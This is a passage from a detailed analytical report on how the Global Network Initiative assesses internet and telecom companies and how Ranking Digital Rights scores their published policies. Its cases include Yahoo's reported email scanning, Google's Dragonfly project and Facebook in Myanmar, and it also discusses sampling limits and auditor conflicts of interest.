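Yahoo called the article misleading and said in a statement published by The Intercept (2016), "The mail scanning described in the article does not exist on our systems." The statement was in the present tense, so it did not rule out scanning in 2015, and IBTimes UK's *Yahoo and ACLU challenge US government to declassify forced surveillance orders* describes reports that the security team had removed the software after finding it. Other details were also in doubt. The privacy professionals' association IAPP relayed a theory from the former journalist Declan McCullagh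 that the government had given Yahoo signatures of malicious software to look for. Two weeks after the story broke, Yahoo asked the US director of national intelligence to declassify an order it had received, according to Reuters' *Yahoo, ACLU Press U.S. to Disclose Secret Surveillance Orders* (2016). Yahoo had therefore received an order, but the public account of what it required rests on anonymous sources.

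The favourable determination probably did not cover the scanning, which seems to have fallen between two assessments. When the Global Network Initiative (2016) announced the results, it quoted Sara Nordbrand of the Church of Sweden, an investor member, who said the assessment cycle had "ended in 2014". If she meant the period under review, the scanning came after it. The next period began on 1 July 2016, more than a year after the security team found the software.

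Better timing might not have helped. If an assessor had been interviewing Yahoo's staff in the spring of 2015, Bell could not lawfully have described a classified directive. The security team, an obvious place to ask about threats to users' privacy, knew nothing until May. Stamos's move to Facebook became public in June, but the announcement mentioned no problems at Yahoo.

An assessor could still have asked whether the security team had to review any software that Yahoo wrote to satisfy a government demand. Answering would have revealed no secrets, and if Reuters' sources are right, a truthful answer would have exposed a weakness in Yahoo's procedures. Yahoo would have looked better on the indirect tests that Human Rights Watch proposed, scoring well for challenging surveillance because it had fought a FISA demand in 2007. It lost, and the defeat may have discouraged it from fighting again,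 since Mayer and other executives complied in 2015 partly because they expected to lose.

Even with full access, the board might have reached the same verdict. Some surveillance lawyers told Reuters that Yahoo could have contested the breadth of the directive and the demand that it write new software, while others defended its decision to comply. GNI's guidelines do not require a company to challenge every improper demand, and they let it consider the likelihood of success and the cost, so the board could have disagreed with the decision and still found that Yahoo acted in good faith.

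### Google's Dragonfly project

In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Google had stopped running an earlier one in 2010. On 28 August a coalition of campaigners sent an open letter, listed by Access Now, that asked Google to break its silence and explain how it would protect human rights. At least one employee resigned in protest, and on 27 November a group of employees published a letter calling on Google to cancel the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had cancelled it, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

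GNI's third assessment of Google covered 1 July 2016 to 1 July 2018, according to the press freedom group Media Rights Agenda. That period ended a month before the news broke. Google was almost certainly working on the project during the period, so there was work on it for an assessor to find.

No American secrecy law is known to have prevented Google from telling its assessor about the project this time. The assessor had a duty of confidentiality, but Google could also have withheld the project as confidential business information. Microsoft, which competed with Google in search, was also a GNI member. The campaigners who suggest cases did not know about the project, so they could not suggest it.

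The assessor's best chance of learning about Dragonfly was in the cases on due diligence, which GNI recommends for every company. An assessor could have asked which countries Google was thinking of entering and what human rights reviews it had begun. China was the obvious country to ask about because of how GNI came to exist, and the risks there had grown since Google's last attempt. According to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a law in force since June 2017 required real-name registration, content controls and the storage of data inside China, the practice that had exposed Shi Tao. It was unclear, according to the same article, how Google had ever planned to reconcile Dragonfly with its GNI commitments.

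GNI's board members almost certainly knew about the project by the time the third cycle ended in late 2019. Google's *Respecting rights* reported in April 2020 that the company had still received a favourable determination. That verdict can be defended, because Google never launched the service, GNI does not forbid its members to enter restrictive countries, and the board judges effort across a whole company. Google might even have argued that cancelling the project proved that its safeguards worked, though the cancellation followed months of protest by its staff and campaigners.

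EFF's warning about secrets that governments impose on companies does not explain this case, because Google itself chose to keep Dragonfly quiet. A change in surveillance law would have let Yahoo tell its assessor more, but it would have made no difference to Google.

### The months between assessment periods

The public part of the Dragonfly affair, from the first reports to Google's statement to the Senate, fell between two assessment periods. The fourth cycle covered events only from 1 October 2019, three months after that statement. Similar gaps separate the other periods.

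| Cycle | Period under review | Gap before the next period | What happened in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Apparently ended in 2014 | At least 18 months | Yahoo's reported email scanning |
| Third | 1 July 2016 to 1 July 2018 | 15 months | Dragonfly's exposure and cancellation |
| Fourth | 1 October 2019 to 1 October 2021 | 6 or 12 months | First weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
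| Fifth (returning companies) | 1 April 2022 to 31 December 2024, or 1 October 2022 to 30 June 2025 | Not yet known | |

For a company in the later group of the fifth cycle, the assessment periods left out 27 of the 108 months from July 2016 through June 2025, a quarter of the total.

The process review partly makes up for this, because policies usually last longer than the events that test them. But it describes a company's policies as they stood on the last day of the period. If a company weakened a rule during a gap and restored it before the next period closed, the assessor would not need to mention the change unless it affected one of the cases.

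GNI also publishes the dates in advance. The May 2024 toolkit gave the end dates of returning companies' periods seven or 13 months ahead. There is no evidence that any company has timed a decision to avoid an assessment, and other considerations matter more than GNI when companies decide when to launch a product. Still, a check that covered every month would take little more work, since assessors could choose the same number of cases from a longer period.

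### What eight cases can prove

Case studies can establish that something happened. Human Rights Watch describes an example from the 2014 results in which a government told a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, received no reply and left the results up. This is good evidence that the company could refuse, but not of how often it did.

To estimate how often a company makes mistakes, an assessor would need a much larger sample, drawn at random. If an assessor drew only eight government demands at random, and the company mishandles a share *p* of all its demands, the chance of finding all eight handled correctly would be (1 − *p*)⁸. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 31 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, eight faultless cases rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent. A company that mishandled one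 demand in four would still produce eight faultless cases about 10 percent of the time.

Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent would require 59 cases without a failure, and ruling out 1 percent would require 299. An assessor could not study anywhere near 299 cases in depth, but a company's internal auditors could check that many records if each check were brief.

The Global Network Initiative's cases show less than this calculation suggests, even if they are treated as random. Only four of the recommended eight concern specific government demands, and four faultless cases are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. In the fourth cycle, GNI classed 39 of the 88 cases as involving a specific request, or between three and four per company. The calculation also assumes that the assessor notices every mistake. After eight apparently faultless cases, an assessor who noticed only half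 of the mistakes could rule out only failure rates above 62 percent, rather than above 31 percent.

Combining all 88 cases would lower the limit to about 3 percent, but that would describe an average across 11 companies, which could hide one careless company among ten careful ones. The number of cases per company has also fallen, from almost 12 in the second cycle (59 cases at five companies) to eight in the fourth.

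The cases are not chosen at random, which is partly an advantage for finding serious failures. If a company received 5,000 demands and badly mishandled one, a random draw of eight would include it about once in 600 attempts, whereas a campaigner who had read about it could suggest it as a case. Most of the fourth cycle's cases came from such suggestions. But outsiders can only suggest cases they know about, and they learned of Yahoo's scanning and of Dragonfly too late to suggest either for the assessments then under way.

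A failure rate also gives every demand equal weight. The directive to Yahoo would have counted as one demand among thousands, but Reuters reported that the company complied by scanning hundreds of millions of email accounts.

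## How companies influenced the assessments

The companies that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses also help run the assessment. GNI has a safeguard for each power this gives the companies.

| What companies can do | GNI's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Vote on other companies' verdicts | The company under assessment leaves before the vote, and no group can pass a verdict alone |
| Fund GNI through annual dues | GNI also seeks money from foundations and governments |
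| Choose and pay the assessor | Accreditation, independence criteria and a 12-month bar on employment |
| Write the first draft | The assessor verifies it and writes the evaluation |
| Agree to the list of cases | The assessor gives written reasons for leaving out a suggested case |
| Keep non-public information out of reports | The assessor states whether access was sufficient |

### Board seats and membership fees

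Companies held 10 of the 22 seats on the board that judged the fourth cycle of assessments. The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, provides for a smaller board of up to six company members, three members from campaign groups, two academics, one investor and an independent chair. The companies' share of seats has barely changed, from 45 to 46 percent.

Like the review task force, the board decides by a vote of two-thirds of all members and at least half of each group. On a board of 13, an unfavourable verdict needs nine votes, including three from companies, so any four companies can block it. On the old board of 22, the same rule would have required five of the ten company votes. The other groups can block a favourable verdict in the same way.

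The company under assessment cannot vote, but an alternate from another company can vote in its place, so the companies as a group can keep all six votes.

The companies that do vote have an interest in the outcome. In March 2026 the Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* listed voting members from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia and Orange, and alternates from Cloudflare, Ericsson, Telenor, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. All ten were due for assessment in the fifth cycle. A company that votes against another may later face that company's vote, which is a reason to be lenient. It may also have a reason to be strict, since a company that spends heavily on human rights gains nothing by sharing its reputation with one that does not. GNI keeps the votes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which motive is stronger.

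The two-thirds rule also applies to expulsion, special review and any important change to the assessment process. The power to block these decisions helps companies more than campaigners, because a failed vote changes nothing and campaigners are more likely to want stricter checks.

Companies pay annual dues, while campaigners, academics and investors pay only nominal ones. If GNI expelled a company, it would therefore lose income as well as access to the company's records. GNI's charter does not give the amounts. The board also has to plan GNI's work around "the level of company participation and available funding", and four companies can block any change in what companies owe.

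### Choosing and paying the assessor

The 12-month bar on taking a job with an assessed company also covers assessing it again, according to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) FAQ. But assessments happen every two to three years, so the bar has expired by the time the company next needs an assessor. A firm that wants the work again still has a reason to please its client. GNI's rules on gifts and outside interests help prevent bribes and side deals, but the company still picks the firm and pays it.

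No GNI assessor is publicly known to have softened a report to keep a client. The best evidence on how auditing a client can affect an auditor's reports comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

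Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify those who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a limit GNI's toolkit lacks.

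The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples.
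- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants that had stayed in the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors there had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

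The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the penalties. The regulator seldom punished small violations severely, but it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

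The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for instance if the colleges colluded with the auditors.

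GNI's member companies hire their own assessors, which is normal. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently, and they believe that all such markets have the same conflict of interest. But the conflict could affect GNI's assessments much less than it affected audits in Gujarat. Many of Gujarat's auditors charged too little to do the work at all, whereas GNI's assessors include large law firms that spend up to six months on a company and have reputations to protect.

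The results on pollution apply less well to GNI than the results on false reports. The plants had reason to fear a regulator that could cut off their electricity, and GNI has no comparable penalty. GNI also could not easily pay its assessors for accuracy, because a second visitor can check a pollution reading, but two honest assessors might disagree about whether a company acted in good faith.

GNI could still borrow other parts of the design. It could assign assessors at random from its accredited pool and pay them itself with money collected from companies. A second firm could recheck 20 percent of the cases, or about 18 of the 88 in the fourth cycle. It would check questions that have right answers, such as what a government demanded and what the company handed over. The drawbacks are that more people would see confidential files and companies would spend time explaining themselves to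 unfamiliar firms. GNI could reduce the second drawback by assigning a firm for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for settings where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

### First drafts and the choice of cases

A company that writes the first draft can influence the report most easily by leaving things out, because the assessor can test every statement in the draft but has to work out independently what is missing. The Global Network Initiative's toolkit reduces this risk for the case studies, which should be based on original documents and interviews with people who handled the case. For the process review, the company decides which supporting documents to attach, though the assessor can ask for more.

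Halfway through an assessment, the assessor discusses progress and any concerns with GNI's staff. The company may attend this meeting, which could discourage the assessor from complaining about the company. Assessors who have trouble getting information can also contact the staff at other times.

A company must agree to the cases used in its assessment, which amounts to a veto. In the fourth cycle, 68 cases responded to suggestions from non-company members, but GNI does not say how many suggestions the companies turned down. Readers therefore cannot tell how often companies used this veto. The assessors' written reasons for leaving out cases would help to show this, but they are in the confidential reports.

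### What confidentiality buys

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) defends confidentiality by arguing that companies speak more openly when their words will not become public. In its report on the fourth cycle, GNI argues that campaigners learn about internal procedures they would otherwise never see, and that companies get useful advice. It adds that publishing too much could make it harder for companies to resist improper government demands. This last point is persuasive, because if a company resists a government by delaying its answers and interpreting each order narrowly, a published description of those tactics would help that government draft better orders.

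Confidentiality also restrains the people who are supposed to balance the companies' power. GNI's charter forbids board members to reveal even the subject of a confidential discussion, and those who do risk expulsion from GNI. A campaigner who loses a vote on a company cannot explain the objection in public, so having campaigners on the board adds credibility to a verdict whether or not they agreed with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation avoided this position by resigning. In the fifth cycle, members of the review task force may attach a signed statement to the record of a verdict, but the statement goes to the board, not the public.

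The board and the assessed companies also agree on what GNI will tell the public, including how individual board members should answer questions from outsiders. GNI released its fourth-cycle report without the detailed case summaries and promised them in a later supplement, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023).

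GNI's claim that confidentiality produces candour is hard to test, because what companies admit in confidence is not published. But GNI could publish some information, such as vote totals, without revealing to hostile governments how a company handles their demands. Vote totals would show whether the non-company members were divided or unanimous.

### GNI's scope and Facebook in Myanmar

The scope of an assessment also affects its result. GNI looks at how companies respond to governments. Bennett Freeman, who co-founded GNI and was its board secretary from 2010 to 2020, writes in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* (multistakeholder initiatives) that GNI does not cover how companies moderate content under their own rules or use their customers' data for their own purposes. This leaves out much of what Google and Meta do with personal information, since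 both earn most of their money from advertising. Freeman thinks GNI has lost credibility because people assume that it protects free expression and privacy online in general.

Facebook's role in Myanmar shows how much can fall outside this scope. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. In 2018 UN investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective. That November, after commissioning a study from BSR, the business association that had helped set up GNI, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

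The Myanmar army's campaign fell within GNI's third assessment period, and Facebook is not known to have received an unfavourable determination for that period. GNI's principles deal with governments that demand user data or the removal of content. The army was part of the state, but the main problem was what soldiers and others posted. GNI could therefore have correctly given a favourable verdict to a company that handled every government demand in Myanmar properly but let its service spread hatred.

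GNI's current assessment questionnaire includes questions about how a company identifies risks in new products, individual countries and conflict zones. An assessor could use them to find out, for example, how many of Facebook's moderators read Burmese. But the board would still be judging the company's effort to carry out principles about government demands.

GNI had good reason to start with government demands for data or censorship, because companies and campaigners could unite against improper ones. Scrutiny of companies' own advertising or content rules would have divided them. However, GNI's scope is now difficult to widen, because any four companies can block a change to its core documents and so keep their content rules and advertising outside the assessment.

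### New York University's withdrawal

In February 2016 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) over its direction and the terms on which telecom companies were joining. The centre's statement, *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), explains the decision. The centre had been a member since 2013, and the statement's two writers had taken part in the negotiations that created GNI.

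GNI had just admitted seven telecom companies as observers and had already settled the terms on which they would become full members in 2017. The centre wanted GNI to admit them as observers but leave the membership terms open while all the members discussed what GNI was for. It argued that members disagreed even about what they could reasonably expect of a company facing government demands, and that fixing the terms first would make reform harder.

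The statement's most serious charge was that over the previous year the board had "retreated from this fundamental commitment" to examine whether companies complied with GNI's standards. It gives no example, and later events only partly support the charge. The board completed its second cycle of verdicts later that year, and the 2018/19 cycle added seven companies, six of them telecom operators, so the arrival of the telecom industry did not end the assessments. But GNI's loose standard of effort gives the charge some support.

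The centre also criticised GNI's finances, putting its annual budget at well under $1 million and writing that GNI struggled to perform its most basic functions. GNI had not won significant, lasting support from foundations, so it relied more on the companies' dues. With so little money, it would have had difficulty paying for a second opinion on an assessor's work.

### Wider studies of the model

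Dorothée Baumann-Pauly, Justine Nolan, Auret van Heerden and Michael Samway were more optimistic in their 2017 study of GNI and the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in clothing factories and on farms. They examined whether each body made its rules in a fair and inclusive way (input legitimacy) and whether the rules worked (output legitimacy). They argued that bodies devoted to a single industry had great potential to fill gaps left by governments. Samway was a founding board member of GNI and van Heerden had led the Fair Labor Association, so they knew unusually well how these bodies worked but also had a stake in the study's conclusions.

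MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is much harsher about GNI and 39 other multistakeholder bodies that set international standards. It concludes that such bodies are not effective tools for holding companies accountable or protecting people from abuse. The study grew out of research that began at Harvard Law School in 2010. Over a decade, the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and observed meetings.

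According to MSI Integrity, the design of these bodies had let companies keep their power. Campaigners generally needed companies' support to pass reforms and had less money and time for long procedures. Of the bodies that disclosed their board members, only 13 percent included people from the affected populations. Most bodies required no unannounced audits. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

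Much of this evidence comes from other industries. Farming, forestry and fishing account for 40 percent of the bodies in the study, and GNI is the only one devoted to technology. The researchers caution that their conclusions may not apply equally to every body. The criticism of unannounced audits matters less for GNI, because a surprise visit adds little when an assessor mainly reads old case files and interviews staff.

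Other criticisms of GNI are well founded. Its voting rules let companies block reforms, and it reserves no board seats for users who have suffered from censorship or surveillance. In its charter, GNI promises a complaints procedure but states that until one exists, it will forward any complaint about a company to that company.

In an article replying to the study, Freeman argues that GNI and similar bodies were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and that it is too early to give up on these bodies. Their procedures force companies to show campaigners and others what they have done to keep their promises. Freeman concedes that it is hard to prove a link between those promises and better outcomes, especially when success means that something bad did not happen.

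Both sides want laws as well as voluntary commitments, and MSI Integrity accepts that these bodies are useful for learning and building trust. The two sides disagree about whether such a body can hold a company to account. MSI Integrity found that the bodies could achieve good results when companies were committed, but could do little when that commitment broke down. GNI's public record contains no case in which the board confronted a company that refused to improve, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

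## How Ranking Digital Rights scores companies

Because Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores only public documents, companies have much less influence over their scores than over their assessments by the Global Network Initiative (GNI). They cannot choose the researcher or exclude a published document from the evaluation.

### From published policies to a score

RDR picks companies with huge numbers of users, operations in many countries, and services that matter for free expression and privacy. Its 2025 ranking covered 14 platform companies and 43 of their services, including Gmail, WhatsApp and TikTok. In 2026, RDR covered the mobile and broadband services of 12 telecom operators in their home markets.

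Researchers score each company on 58 indicators in three categories, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*. The governance indicators include whether senior managers oversee human rights and whether staff receive training. The freedom of expression indicators cover a company's content rules, how it enforces them, and how it responds when a government wants something removed. The privacy indicators cover what the company collects about its users, how long it keeps the data, and who else gets it. Each indicator consists of narrower questions called elements. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) assesses more than 300 aspects of company policies.

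Before the research begins, RDR notifies the companies and sets a cut-off date. One team of researchers collects the policies in force on that date and answers every question. A second team checks the answers. RDR's staff settle any disagreements and then compare companies to make sure the researchers applied each question in the same way. Each company sees its preliminary results and can comment, but RDR changes a score only if the company cites a public document that supports the change. After a second comparison across companies, the staff calculate the final scores.

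A company gets 100 points for fully disclosing the information an element covers, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A service's score on an indicator is the average of its scores on that indicator's elements, excluding any that do not apply. For most indicators, the company's score is the average of its services' scores. The company's total score is the average of its indicator scores.

RDR averages scores across indicators, so a category with more indicators counts for more. Governance has 11 indicators, freedom of expression 24 and privacy 23. According to World Benchmarking Alliance figures, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, scored 11 out of 100 on governance but 43 overall in 2025. If the three categories had counted equally, its total would have been 37.

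### One indicator worked through

Indicator P11a measures whether a company regularly publishes data about government demands for user information. The American operator AT&T scored 80 on this indicator in 2022. The answers below come from Ranking Digital Rights' *P11a. Data about government demands for user information*.

| Does AT&T publish... | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| the number of demands by country? | Yes | 100 |
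| separate numbers for stored data and real-time access? | Partial | 50 |
| the number of accounts affected? | Partial | 50 |
| whether demands sought the content of communications? | Partial | 50 |
| the legal authority behind the demands? | Yes | 100 |
| demands that come from court orders? | Yes | 100 |
| the number it complied with, by category? | Partial | 50 |
| the types of demand that the law forbids it to disclose? | Yes | 100 |
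| the data at least once a year? | Yes | 100 |
| the data as a structured file? | Yes | 100 |

Six full answers at 100 points each and four partial answers at 50 average 80. AT&T's prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and broadband services all had the same answers, so the company also scored 80 on this indicator. Because there are 58 indicators, that score adds about 1.4 points to a total out of 100.

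Choosing the answers involves judgement, because "partial" covers everything between a little and almost all of what an element requires. A stricter reader who marked AT&T's four partial answers as "no" would have given it a score of 60, and a more generous one could have given it 100. The equal weights are also debatable, because a company earns as many points for offering the data as a structured file as for revealing how many demands it obeyed.

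Companies can also reach the same score in different ways. In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) gave both Google and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, 75 on this indicator. Kakao did not list demands by country, as Google did, but it fully reported how many accounts were affected, which Google did only in part. Maréchal acknowledges that some critics think this sort of simplification makes human rights indices nearly meaningless, but that goes too far for RDR, because it publishes the separate answers and readers can ignore the total.

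### What a score can and cannot verify

A reader who doubts AT&T's score can check its transparency report for the figures. RDR has also released its data for every edition since 2015. A score is therefore good evidence that a company had published a particular promise or figure by a particular date.

An RDR score is much weaker evidence of a company's conduct than of its disclosure. On indicator P11a, a company that obeyed every government demand could score as well as one that fought most of them, as long as both published their numbers. RDR's researchers also cannot check those numbers against a company's internal records.

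Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2025) reports wide criticism of Google for failing to enforce its own advertising rules against graphic advertisements from the Israeli government. It also gives Google credit for publishing those rules and explaining how it enforces them. Google can earn this credit even if the criticism is correct, because only the published rules and explanations affect the score.

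Ranking Digital Rights' assessment of Vodafone has a similar mismatch. In March 2025 Germany's data protection authority fined the company's German subsidiary €45 million, partly for failing to supervise the agencies it worked with. The assessment, *Vodafone Group Plc*, scored the company's British services. It mentions the fine but finds that Vodafone's security policies had improved.

A company can gain or lose points by changing its wording. Samsung improved its privacy score in 2025 partly by stating that it would notify users and the authorities without delay after a data breach, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). Vodafone lost credit in 2026 partly because it no longer stated explicitly that it would notify the authorities without undue delay. Such statements are useful because customers can quote them after a breach, but these changes don't prove that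 either company would act differently.

Some disclosures are easier to confirm than others. Meta turned on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger, which RDR counted among the company's improvements. Outside security researchers can examine whether an app encrypts messages, but not how Meta's lawyers respond to police requests.

Another gap is that when a company's policies differ by country, RDR normally scores only the version that applies in its home market. For Meta, that is the privacy policy for American users. Under this rule, a ranking in 2004 would have scored Yahoo on its American policies and ignored the terms that Shi Tao accepted in China. The rule probably makes some companies look better than they are. When Ranking Digital Rights (2026) released the telecom ranking, Jan Rydzak of RDR said that operators were consistently less transparent outside their home markets.

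RDR's scores also depend partly on GNI. One governance indicator gives credit for working with outside groups, ideally through membership of a body such as GNI. Vodafone lost points with RDR because it left GNI in 2024 or 2025, which also explains its absence from GNI's fifth assessment cycle. The deduction is reasonable because, although Vodafone promised to keep following GNI's principles, GNI would no longer check whether it did. But the overlap means that a company's good results with both organisations are not two separate confirmations.

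### Companies that the law silences

RDR does not adjust its scores for national law. Its *2020 Research Process* says that it judges companies on what they do or fail to do "regardless of the reason". A company that a government forbids to publish the number of demands it receives loses the same points as one that chooses not to publish it. When RDR launched its first index, New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (2015) acknowledged that every ranked company faced some legal requirement that hurt its performance.

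RDR softens the rule a little. On P11a, a company can earn points by listing the types of demands it is not allowed to disclose, as AT&T did. RDR also comments on how the law in a company's home country may have affected its results, and encourages companies to lobby for better laws.

The rule makes sense for users, who are equally uninformed whether the company or the government chose to withhold the information. It works less well for judging companies, because a zero doesn't show whether a company could lawfully have published more. Five of the 12 telecom operators scored zero on P11a in 2022, including Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates and Airtel of India.

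### The cut-off date and X's missing report

A common cut-off date lets RDR compare companies at the same moment, but the results are already old when RDR publishes them. In 2015 the cut-off came about a month before the index. The 2025 platform ranking appeared on 28 April 2025, almost nine months after its cut-off date of 1 August 2024.

X, formerly Twitter, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. It released one in September 2024, a few weeks after the cut-off for the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) assessment. X's overall score fell by 14.62 points from 2022, the largest decline in the index's history, and RDR's *Score changes since 2022* (2025) states in a footnote that the assessment left out the new report.

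The exclusion probably does not account for the whole fall. Seven indicators cover figures that a transparency report might contain, such as the numbers of government demands and posts removed. Even if X had gone from zero to full marks on all seven, its total would have risen by only about 13 points. RDR attributes much of the decline to other changes, including X's lack of disclosure about who in the company oversees human rights.

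If X had released the report a few weeks earlier, in July, RDR would have had to score it, and the two years without reports would have affected the result less. The score depends on what is public at the cut-off, so it is a poor record of what happened between editions.

The same cut-off excluded the risk assessment that Google had to submit under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The EU released that assessment in November 2024. RDR criticised Google for disclosing little about its human rights assessments of how it enforces its policies. The risk assessment might have answered part of this criticism, and it was already public by the time readers saw RDR's findings.

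### Why RDR relies on disclosure

Since its first index, RDR has faced the objection that it ignores companies' conduct. MacKinnon (2015), in *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable*, agreed that research into companies' undisclosed practices was essential, such as that done by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. But she argued that society should demand commitments and disclosure as a minimum, because companies are much harder to hold to account without them. She called the index "a diagnostic test, not a certification tool" and hoped that researchers would use its findings to decide what to investigate.

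New America, the Washington think tank that then housed RDR, also said that RDR did not track whether companies carried out their policies. It expected other researchers to do the local testing and monitoring.

This division of labour is sensible and practical. Researchers can read the policies of dozens of services without anyone's permission, whereas a serious investigation of a single service may need technical skills, money and luck. A published promise also gives investigators something definite to test. But RDR cannot make anyone investigate, and until somebody does, people who have not read MacKinnon's warning may mistake a high score for a certificate.

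### How changes in the method affect comparisons

The index has grown from 31 indicators in its first edition to 58 in the current one. The "more than 300" aspects that RDR assesses are counted at a finer level than indicators, so that figure should not be compared with the original 31.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 31 | New America |
| 2019 | 24 | 35 | New America |
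| 2020 | 26 | 58 | New America |
| 2022 | 14 platforms and 12 telecoms, ranked separately | 58 | New America |
| 2025 | 14 platforms | 58 | World Benchmarking Alliance |
| 2026 | 12 telecoms | 58 | Independent |

The largest break in the scores came in 2020, when RDR added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Google's score dropped from 61 to 48 and Microsoft's from 62 to 50. Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) attributes the fall in most scores that year to the new indicators. Most of the drop on a chart of Google's total from 2017 to 2025 therefore came from harder questions, though it could be mistaken for a collapse in transparency.

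RDR also split some old indicators. In 2015, a single indicator covered data about all requests for user information, and only one of its elements covered requests from private parties. Since 2020, private requests have had their own indicator, P11b. A company that scores 80 on government demands but publishes nothing about private ones now averages 40 across the two indicators. Under the 2015 rules, it would have lost credit on only one element.

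A company's rank can change even when RDR's questions stay the same, because RDR may examine different services or companies. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Google LLC*, Google lost first place in 2019 after RDR added Google Drive, whose policies were less clear. In 2025 Google came second, helped by X's fall and Yahoo's removal from the list.

The 2022 and 2025 platform rankings used the same indicators, so they are easier to compare. But RDR rechecks earlier answers in each round and sometimes revises them. X's published total fell by 16 points, from 56 to 40, but the drop was 14.62 points after RDR's corrections. Telefónica scored 57 in both 2022 and 2026 even though it had become slightly less transparent. Revisions to earlier answers hid the decline, according to a footnote in Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Comparing RDR's revised answers to individual questions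 is therefore a better way to measure change over time than subtracting one published total from another.

### Hosts, gaps and money

RDR has changed hosts twice since 2023. It spent its first decade at New America and moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance on 1 January 2024. The Alliance promised in *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America* that RDR would gain a wider coalition of organisations that rank companies. RDR dropped Yahoo from the 2025 edition because the company, by then owned by private equity, did not fit the Alliance's selection criteria. Yahoo had done comparatively well in earlier editions, and its users lost a public check on the company for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

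In April 2026 RDR became independent again. The design organisation Superbloom is now its fiscal sponsor, which means it handles money for RDR, which has no legal entity of its own. The International Corporate Accountability Roundtable, a campaign group, helps lead the research.

During these years the rankings became less frequent. After 2022, the next platform ranking came three years later and the next telecom ranking four years later. The longer gaps weaken the pressure on companies, since a firm that withdraws a policy soon after one cut-off may have years to restore it before losing points. The work is slow. The 2025 edition covered 43 services and had more than 300 questions, so it required thousands of answers, each checked a second time. Ranking Digital Rights' *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists a core team of five, who had help from the research partner Open MIC.

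Unlike GNI, which depends on dues from the companies it assesses, RDR takes no money from companies and has to raise funds elsewhere. Maréchal wrote in 2015 that foundations such as MacArthur, Ford and Open Society were funding rankings of this kind, and that such projects had to keep persuading funders the money was well spent. RDR's staff describe funding cuts across the human rights field since early 2025, and pressure on groups like theirs to accept corporate money, in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*. They now ask readers for donations to pay for future editions, and they plan to investigate more kinds of company, including those that sell generative AI.

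## Whether companies changed after being scored

Companies often publish more after Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores them. It is harder to tell whether they also behave differently, and whether the score contributed to either change. A telecom operator might publish its first privacy policy because of a low score, a new law or a question from investors. In each case, it might still handle its customers' data as it did before.

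### Scores from 2015 to 2026

Google came first in the 2015 index with 65 percent, and Vodafone led the telecom operators with 54 percent. Only six of the 16 companies reached 50 percent, and nearly half scored below 25 percent, according to New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights* (2016).

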